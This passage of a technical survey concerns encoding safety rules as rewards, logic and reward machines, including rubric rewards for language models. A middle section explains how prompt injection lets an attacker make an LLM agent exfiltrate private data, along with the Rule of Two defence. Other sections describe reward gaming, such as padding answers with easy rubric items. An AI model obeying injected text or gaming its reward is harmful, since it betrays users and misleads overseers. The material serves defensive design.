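Time limits also add states. If the robot takes ten measurements per second, an exception that lasts 3 seconds needs about 30 states to count down. *Towards a Digital Highway Code using Formal Modelling and Verification of Timed Automata* (2022) translates traffic rules into automata with clocks, where one clock can replace the countdown states. It also suggests running several rules' automata side by side to look for conflicts. Suppose one rule requires the robot to leave a crossing within 10 seconds, and another limits it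 to 1 m/s after it bumps into something. If the robot bumps into something at the start of a 12 m crossing, it needs at least 12 seconds to leave, so it has to break one of the two rules. A search through the combined states would find this conflict before any robot encountered it.

### What step-by-step rewards cannot express

Without such a memory, a reward that depends only on the current step cannot express some tasks. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of an agent on a grid that should always move in the same direction, whichever direction it chooses. Its state is just its position. If "always left" and "always up" are both best, then left and up are both best moves in every square, so a policy that mixes them is just as good.

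Their second example is an either-but-not-both rule. Suppose a robot passes two gates on every round, and should sign in at exactly one of them. The reward at each gate depends only on what the robot does there, so the total is a sum with one part per gate:

| Signs in at | Total reward | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|
| Neither gate | 0 | no |
| The first gate only | g | yes |
| The second gate only | h | yes |
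| Both gates | g + h | no |

The two acceptable totals add up to g + h, and so do the two unacceptable ones, so the acceptable totals cannot both be higher than the unacceptable ones. This is the same zero interaction contrast, now between actions at different places. The problem disappears if the robot's state also records whether it has already signed in.

If the robot may sign in at one gate or neither, but not at both, no reward makes the three acceptable policies equally good and the unacceptable one worse. But if the acceptable policies only have to score higher than the unacceptable one, subtracting 1 for each sign-in is enough, because the totals are then 0, −1, −1 and −2. A conjunctive rule therefore has the same limits when it is spread over two places as when it applies within a single moment.

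Abel and colleagues also provide a fast way to test whether any reward can express a task. For a known environment with a finite number of states, their algorithm calculates how often each acceptable policy visits each state, and does the same for policies that differ from it in one action. It then searches for rewards that rank the acceptable policies above these others, and reports if none exist. They ran it on random tasks in small environments, mostly with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the tasks had no suitable reward, and this became more common as the acceptable policies differed more from one another. Random sets of policies are not much like safety rules, so these results don't show how often a real safety rule would lack a suitable reward.

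A task may have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them. This matters for robots that work in many places, because a designer who tests a reward on one street map can't assume that it expresses the same task on another.

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) points out that these limits apply to a single reward defined on the same states as the task. A reward machine avoids them by adding states. Using several rewards, each with its own required minimum total, also avoids them. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that this method can single out any set of policies that always take the same action in the same state. For the two gates, one reward could add 1 for each sign-in and another could subtract 1. Requiring the first to total at least 1 and the second at least −1 allows exactly one sign-in.

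Skalse and Abate use a broader theorem to show that a single reward generally cannot rank policies the way a limit does. Suppose a designer ranks policies by their expected totals on several rewards. If any single reward gives the same ranking, then a weighted sum of the original rewards does too. Strict priority orders and rankings by the worst of several totals therefore have no equivalent single reward, except in trivial cases. The theorem does not rule out interaction terms such as A·B, because the expected totals of A and B do not determine the expected total of A·B.

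Some rules concern what an agent could do. "Always be able to return to the depot" forbids a robot from entering a courtyard whose gate locks behind it, even if the robot has no plans to go back. On a known map, the designer can penalise every place from which return is impossible, but no single reward works on all maps. LTL cannot express the rule either, because its formulas describe only what actually happens. Other logics, such as computation tree logic, can describe what is possible.

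### Comparing logic with other methods

Logic and reward machines each have their own limits. Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, compared 17 ways of telling an agent what to do and worked out, for every pair, whether one can express every ranking of policies that the other can. They found five practical methods that can each express something the other four cannot:

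| Method | What it can do |
|---|---|
| Reward machines | pay different amounts depending on past events |
| LTL | treat "never" as absolute |
| Long-run average rewards | ignore everything that happens only early on |
| Rewards with an outer function | give no credit for exceeding a target probability |
| Regularised rewards | make the score depend on how randomly the agent acts |

Treating "never" as absolute can leave a learning agent with no credit for breaking a rule less often. Suppose one robot has a 0.1% chance of breaking the rule at each step and another has a 50% chance. If they run forever, both are certain to break it eventually, so a "never" formula gives both a score of 0. Discounted penalties would score the first robot far higher.

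LTL also gives each trajectory a score of either 0 or 1, so unlike robustness and the violation metrics in rulebooks, it cannot rank three certain outcomes from best to worst.

Some of the methods at the top of the comparison can express everything that the methods below them can, but Subramani and colleagues suspect that no algorithm can optimise them in general. They did not study how hard each method is to use, and they considered only policies that choose actions from the current state of the environment. An agent that also sees the state of its reward machine has more information, so the comparison may understate what reward machines achieve in practice.

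### Complying by avoiding the condition

A rule that begins with "if" is satisfied whenever its condition is false, which logicians call *vacuous* satisfaction. The delivery robot can therefore obey its speed rule by never going near anyone, for example by staying out of busy streets.

Rewarding robustness gives a robot more incentive to avoid people. A robot that stops beside a person has a robustness of 1, the highest possible within 2 m, while one that races past 10 m away has a robustness of 8. If the designer rewards higher values, the robot will make long detours around people even though the rule allows it to pass them slowly. Capping the value at 0 removes this incentive, since all compliant behaviour then gets the same score. The designer also needs a separate reward or rule for completing deliveries, so that a robot loses reward if it avoids every busy street.

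Vacuous satisfaction also distorts test results. Suppose a robot is near people in 50 of 10,000 steps and moves fast in all 50. The formula restricts its speed only in those 50 steps, so its 0% compliance there is more informative than its 99.5% compliance overall.

Maierhofer and colleagues left out a rule about vehicles joining from access ramps because the recordings contained no ramps. They kept the emergency-lane rule, which applies only in slow traffic, and report 100% compliance with it. They say the situations the rule covers did not occur in the recordings, so the score is probably weak evidence of how drivers behave in a traffic jam.

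### Errors in detecting conditions

A robot that fails to detect a person can also break the rule while its sensor data indicate that it is complying. If the sensors miss someone 1.5 m away and report the nearest person at 20 m, the calculated robustness is 18. If the reward depends on what the camera detects, an agent that controls its own camera might even learn during training to look away from people.

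A robustness margin protects against small measurement errors, but not against failing to detect a person. The larger of two measured values is never wrong by more than the larger of their two errors, so if distances are accurate to 0.3 m and speeds to 0.1 m/s, a calculated robustness above 0.3 guarantees that the robot actually complies. The motorway rules include a small margin of this kind, treating a vehicle as stationary if its measured speed is within 0.01 m/s of zero.

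Errors last longer in rules with a memory. If the robot fails to detect a person at one step, its speed rule can still apply at the next, but if it fails to detect a bump, its reward machine stays in "Cleared" and fast steps incur no penalty until it detects another bump. A false alarm keeps the robot slow until a technician arrives. Toro Icarte and colleagues call the component that detects these events the *labelling function*. A reward machine's guarantees depend on this function's accuracy, because the machine has no way to check whether a bump happened.

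### Computing cost

To check a finished trip against the robot's speed rule, the computer only has to calculate two differences at each step and keep the smallest result. Planning a trip that satisfies a formula is much harder, and the worst-case time can grow exponentially, as with mixed-integer constraints.

The number of states grows quickly when the designer combines reward machines. Ten rules with three states each can have 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combined states, and the agent may have to learn what to do in each. Many combinations never occur, and the agent may not need to learn separately for each combination of rules that do not affect one another. But the number of states also grows with the number of road users a rule covers. The motorway rule for following distance applies to each vehicle in range, so a car with 20 vehicles around it must track up to 20 separate 3-second exceptions.

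## Combination rules for agents built on language models

A language model becomes an agent when a developer connects it to tools, such as a web browser, an email account or a database. Each tool may be harmless alone but dangerous when combined with others, so the developer faces the same problem as the designer of the delivery robot.

The main danger is *prompt injection*. Language models follow instructions in the text they read, and they cannot reliably tell the user's instructions from those a stranger has hidden in a web page or an email. Simon Willison, in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), described the combination that lets an attacker steal data this way:

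- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content
- the ability to communicate with the outside world

An agent that can read untrusted content, access private data and send data out can follow an attacker's instructions to fetch the private data and send it to the attacker. Removing any one of these three abilities prevents the theft. The ability to send data out is the hardest to recognise, because an agent can leak data by loading an image or by showing the user a link to click.

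### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends this idea to other kinds of damage. It uses three properties:

- A: the agent processes untrustworthy inputs
- B: the agent has access to sensitive systems or private data
- C: the agent can change state or communicate externally

Changing state includes deleting files and making payments, so the rule also covers an attack that wrecks a company's database without stealing anything. An agent may have at most two of the properties in one session, unless a person approves its actions or they are subject to another reliable check. A new session starts with an empty context window (the text available to the model).

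The name comes from a 2019 guideline for the Chromium browser, which Willison quotes in *Chromium Docs* (2025). Chromium's programmers may combine at most two of three conditions: untrustworthy inputs, an unsafe programming language and high privilege.

Meta's example is an assistant that reads a user's inbox and sends replies. An attacker could send it a spam email with instructions to collect private messages and forward them. The designer can prevent this in three ways:

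| Properties kept | Restriction | Why the theft fails |
|---|---|---|
| B and C | the agent reads email only from trusted senders | the attacker's text never reaches it |
| A and C | the agent works in a test environment without real data | it has nothing worth stealing |
| A and B | the agent writes only to trusted recipients, or a person checks each draft | the data cannot reach the attacker |

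Each restriction makes the assistant less useful. With only B and C, for example, it cannot summarise a message from a new customer.

### A limit compared with a price per property

The Rule of Two is an "at most k of n" rule, so a weighted sum with a threshold represents it exactly. Each property adds one point, and the developer rejects any unsupervised design that scores more than two.

The same sum can include the exception for supervision by adding a variable H, which is 1 if a person approves the agent's actions and 0 otherwise. The rule is then A + B + C − H ≤ 2, which allows all three properties only with approval. But H is also 1 when the person clicks "approve" without reading, which Meta gives as an example of how a design that follows the rule can still fail.

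Penalizing each property separately works much less well. Suppose the developer subtracts 5 points per property from the value of the task and builds any agent whose resulting score is positive.

| Agent | Properties | Value of the task | Allowed by the limit? | Value minus price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarises all email, sends nothing | A, B | 8 | yes | −2 |
| Answers all email unsupervised | A, B, C | 20 | no | 5 |

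The penalty rules out the permitted agent and allows the forbidden one. A penalty of 7 per property would rule out both, but an agent with three properties would be allowed again if its task were worth more than 21. A single penalty of 30 for having all three properties, instead of separate ones, would not affect the permitted agents, but it would still allow the forbidden combination for a task worth 40.

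An additive penalty is also a poor fit because a developer who bases it on the average damage from random attacks will set it too low. Willison argues in *How to stop AI's "lethal trifecta"* that a defence that stops 99% of attacks is inadequate, since an attacker will search for the remaining 1%.

Filters that try to detect injected instructions have done badly against persistent attackers. Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, discusses *The Attacker Moves Second*, a paper whose authors include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. *The Attacker Moves Second* tested 12 published defences with attacks that adapted to each one, and more than 90% of the attacks succeeded against most of them. Most of the defences had originally reported attack success rates near zero. Willison takes this as a strong argument for the Rule of Two, which limits the damage even when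 an injection succeeds.

### Switching from one pair to another

Meta allows an agent to change its pair of properties during a session. For example, an agent can start with A (untrustworthy input) and C (outside action) to browse the internet, then gain access to internal systems if it permanently loses the ability to communicate. The switch must prevent an attack from moving from untrustworthy input to sensitive access and then to outside action.

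The order matters because text stays in the context window after the agent has read it. An agent that no longer has access to the inbox may still have private messages in its context, and an agent that has stopped browsing may still have an attacker's instructions there. There are six possible switches:

| First pair | Second pair | Is theft possible after the switch? |
|---|---|---|
| A and C | A and B | no, the agent can no longer send anything |
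| B and C | A and B | no, for the same reason |
| A and B | A and C | yes, private data may still be in the context |
| A and B | B and C | yes, the attacker's instructions may still be in the context |
| A and C | B and C | yes, the attacker's instructions may still be in the context |
| B and C | A and C | yes, private data may still be in the context |

Counting only the properties the agent has at each moment would allow all six switches, because it never has more than two at once. Counting every property it has had during the session would forbid all six, including the one Meta recommends.

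Like the delivery robot's rule about bumps, the correct check needs memory. The software records whether the agent has read untrustworthy text and whether it has had sensitive access. Once both have happened, it blocks outside actions until a new session begins. If the agent saves notes for the next session, the software has to carry these records over too, because the notes may contain private data or an attacker's instructions.

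### Whether every pair is safe

Meta's original diagram labelled all three pairs "safe". Willison objected that an agent with untrustworthy inputs (A) and the power to change things (C) can do harm even without private data (B). He added that an exception for this pair would spoil the rule's simplicity. The exception would make B irrelevant, because forbidding A and C together already forbids every agent with all three properties.

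Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that B covers access to any sensitive system, not only private data. An agent without B can make changes only where nothing is critical to its user's security, such as in an isolated test environment. Meta also changed the label from "safe" to "lower risk".

Ayzenberg answers the objection by adding to the definition of B, much as NAVSIM's designers included several conditions in "at-fault collision". A developer still has to decide which systems are sensitive. For example, an agent that posts on public forums from a throwaway account may threaten nothing critical to its user, but an attacker could make it flood the forums with spam.

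Meta lists spam, the agent's own mistakes and unnecessary privileges among the threats the rule does not address. An agent with B and C can still delete the wrong files by accident. The rule also does not prevent less serious injections, such as one that puts false information into an answer. It suits some useful agents poorly because they run in the background, where asking a person for approval is impractical.

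### OpenAI's rule-based rewards

Limits on tools do not determine how a model should word a refusal or answer a medical question. Developers usually train this behaviour with rewards, often using a second language model as the grader.

Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, developed such a reward at OpenAI. They divided the desired behaviour into *propositions*, yes-or-no statements such as "the response contains a short apology" and "the response criticises the user". The grader estimates the probability that each is true. The total reward is

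R = preference score + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + …

The preference score comes from a model trained on human ratings of helpfulness. Each φ is a *feature*, a number computed from the user's request and the response.

Some features are the probabilities of single propositions, and others are products of several such probabilities, which makes them interaction terms. Suppose an ideal refusal must decline the request, avoid judging the user and contain nothing forbidden. If the probabilities that a response meets these conditions are 0.9, 0.8 and 1, the product is 0.72. If the response is probably judgmental, and the second probability is only 0.1, the product falls to 0.09. Mu and colleagues calculate such products for five classes of response, from "ideal" to "contains disallowed content", and scale them so that they add up to 1.

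To set the weights, they generated four responses of different quality for each request and ranked them by the rules. They then fitted the weights, aiming to score each better response at least 1 point above each worse one. About 300 requests per category were enough for a low error rate.

The research team compared the result with a model trained only for helpfulness and one trained on human safety ratings. Team members judged the responses without knowing which model had produced them.

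| Training | Responses without disallowed content | Safe requests not refused |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% |
| Human safety ratings | 100% | 84.7% |
| Rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% |

The rule-based model struck the best balance, though it was not the safest. The comparison changed the whole reward at once, so it does not isolate the effect of the multiplied features. A high enough preference score can also outweigh a bad rule-based score in this reward.

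### When easy criteria make up for a missed one

More recent systems often use a *rubric*, a checklist of criteria written for a particular question. The default is still to add or average the scores on these criteria, according to *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026).

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes a problem with summing scores for separate criteria. Each criterion adds a fixed amount, however hard it is to meet. In a medical answer, a reminder to drink water may add as much as the correct decision about whether the patient needs emergency care. A model can therefore raise its score with easy advice while getting the decision wrong.

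The experiment trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on medical questions and scored its answers in two ways. *Coverage* is the score on detailed criteria like those used in training. *Appropriateness* is the score on separate criteria that doctors wrote, such as whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly.

| Version of the model | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| Before rubric training | 26.6 | 54.1 |
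| Trained with a weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Trained with grouped criteria | 35.0 | 36.8 |

The model trained with the sum answered "My baby has a fever" with 10,900 characters and met neither of the doctors' criteria for that case. Cutting the answers by 42% did not improve appropriateness, so length alone does not explain the drop.

In the grouped version, a language model sorts the checklist's criteria into two to five groups before training. A group earns its weight only if all its criteria hold and its *failure clause* does not apply. The clause describes a fault that disqualifies the whole group, such as delaying urgent care. The group scores are still added together, so success in one group can offset failure in another.

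Rewarding a group of criteria only when all of them are met changes how much each improvement adds to the expected reward. Suppose a group has three criteria, and the model meets two of them 90% of the time and the third 20% of the time. If the three are independent, raising the third rate by one percentage point raises the chance of meeting the whole group by 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 points, while raising one of the others by a point adds only 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 points. A sum with equal weights rewards both improvements equally. However, large groups can leave the model with very little reward to learn from. If it meets each of ten independent criteria half the time, it meets all ten about once in 1,000 attempts.

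Grouping the criteria without rewording them recovered a third of the lost appropriateness. Asking the judge for one overall score on the whole checklist recovered nearly 40%, so the evidence does not show that a strict "and" is the only remedy. The full method, which also rewrites the criteria and adds failure clauses, still left the model well below its starting point. Language models, not doctors, scored the answers.

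A test on 300 unmodified cases gives more detail. The experimenters edited answers from the model before training and recorded how each reward changed.

| Edit | Weighted sum | Same criteria, grouped | Grouped, with failure clauses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a relevant item without discussing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| Recommend a needless risky test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Remove the key recommendation | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |

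Merely rephrasing an answer changed the rewards by about 1 point. Grouping therefore stopped the reward for name-dropping but barely penalised removing the key recommendation. One likely reason is that many answers had already failed the relevant group and had no credit left to lose. The failure clauses increased the penalty for bad advice, but name-dropping again earned a small reward.

### Vetoes and dependencies in rubrics

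Several designs from 2026 keep a weighted sum but let serious failures override it, as vetoes do in driving scores. *V-Rubrics* (2026), which trains models to answer questions about images, gives partial credit for each positive criterion, but a confirmed violation of a "pitfall" criterion cancels both this credit and the credit for the final answer.

*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) marks some criteria as essential. The reward falls to zero if a response scores below 0.5 on one of them, or if it only partly meets two. With two essential criteria of equal weight, the results are:

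| Scores on the two criteria | Weighted sum | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 1 and 0.4 | 0.7 | 0 |
| 0.6 and 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |

The last row is an interaction because one partial failure is tolerable, but two or more cancel the reward. In effect, this is an "at most one of n" rule for partial failures.

*RUBAS* (2026), a paper on agent safety, scores each response between −1 and 1 on several dimensions and uses the weighted average as the reward. Breaking a strict criterion overrides the score for that criterion's dimension with a penalty but leaves the other dimensions unchanged. If the penalty is −1 and two other dimensions of equal weight each score 1, the average is still 1/3. A response that breaks no strict criterion but meets only half the criteria in every dimension gets a lower reward, 0. A designer who wants a true veto has to apply it to the total.

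*Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) comes closer to specifying how particular criteria interact. It replaces the flat checklist with a graph of which criteria depend on which, and adjusts each score accordingly. For instance, credit for explaining a diagnosis could depend on whether the diagnosis is right. This lets a designer state a dependency without making every criterion in a group essential, but a person or program must first identify the dependencies.

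### Making a sum behave more like "and"

A designer can also transform each score before adding. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, proposed this for models that should be both helpful and harmless. For each property, they subtract a reference score from the response's raw score r and calculate

u = log σ(r − reference), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

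The *sigmoid* function σ turns any number into a probability, here the probability that a judge would prefer the response to a reference response that is good enough. Adding the logarithms of probabilities corresponds to multiplying the probabilities, so the sum of the u values is the logarithm of the probability that the response is good on every property.

Take two responses with these scores for helpfulness and harmlessness, measured from the reference:

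| Scores | Raw sum | Probabilities | Product | Transformed sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and −4 | 0 | 0.982 and 0.018 | 0.018 | −4.04 |
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.25 | −1.39 |

The raw sums tie, but the transformed sum favours the balanced response. No transformed score can rise above 0, so extreme helpfulness cannot make up for serious harm. When both scores are bad, however, the transformation changes little. Scores of −4 and −4 give −8.04, and scores of −6 and −2 give −8.13, while the raw sum is −8 in both cases.

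This "and" requires every property to be good. Like multiplied driving penalties, it cannot forbid a combination of two properties that are harmless separately. For example, a chatbot may safely state an adult dose of a medicine and may safely advise a baby's parent, but it should not give the adult dose when the parent asks how much to give the baby. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that an "and" may depend on interactions, but their formula assumes that, for a given request and response, judgements of the different properties are independent of one another.

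They tested the method on a small version of Google's PaLM 2 model and counted a response as a success if it beat the original model's typical response on both properties. The transformed sum did better than the best weighted sum of raw scores, both in training and when they picked the best of up to 191 responses. Separate models, rather than people, judged the results.

The reference scores were essential. For helpfulness alone, Wang and colleagues set the reference so that about 15% of the original model's responses to the same request would score above it. The log-sigmoid without a reference gave worse results than raw scores, and subtracting the reference without the log-sigmoid made no difference.

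Fan and colleagues later tested a related transformation, the sigmoid without the logarithm or a reference. It flattens both very low and very high scores, whereas the log-sigmoid keeps lowering the total as a response gets worse. They measured how often each method ranked a whole group of responses correctly, meaning that responses that met more criteria ranked higher.

| Score for each criterion | Groups ranked correctly, first dataset | Second dataset |
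|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 75.3% | 14.9% |
| Sigmoid | 74.6% | 13.5% |
| Yes or no | 31.4% | 2.3% |

The sigmoid did slightly worse than raw scores because it pushes confident judgements so close to 0 or 1 that differences between them almost disappear. This result is weak evidence about how well the log-sigmoid works as an "and", because the test counts how many criteria a response meets. A response that meets nine of ten ranks above one that meets eight, even if the criterion it misses is vital.

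Fan and colleagues also found that equal weights do not give criteria equal influence. The grader may separate good and bad responses by 30 points on one criterion and by 10 on another, so the first counts three times as much. Rescaling the criteria to remove these differences lowered the share of correctly ranked groups in the first dataset from 75.3% to 70.3%, partly because it magnified errors on criteria where the grader was unsure. Their method limits each score to a range between typical low and high scores in the current group of responses, and it ranked responses better than the other methods they compared.
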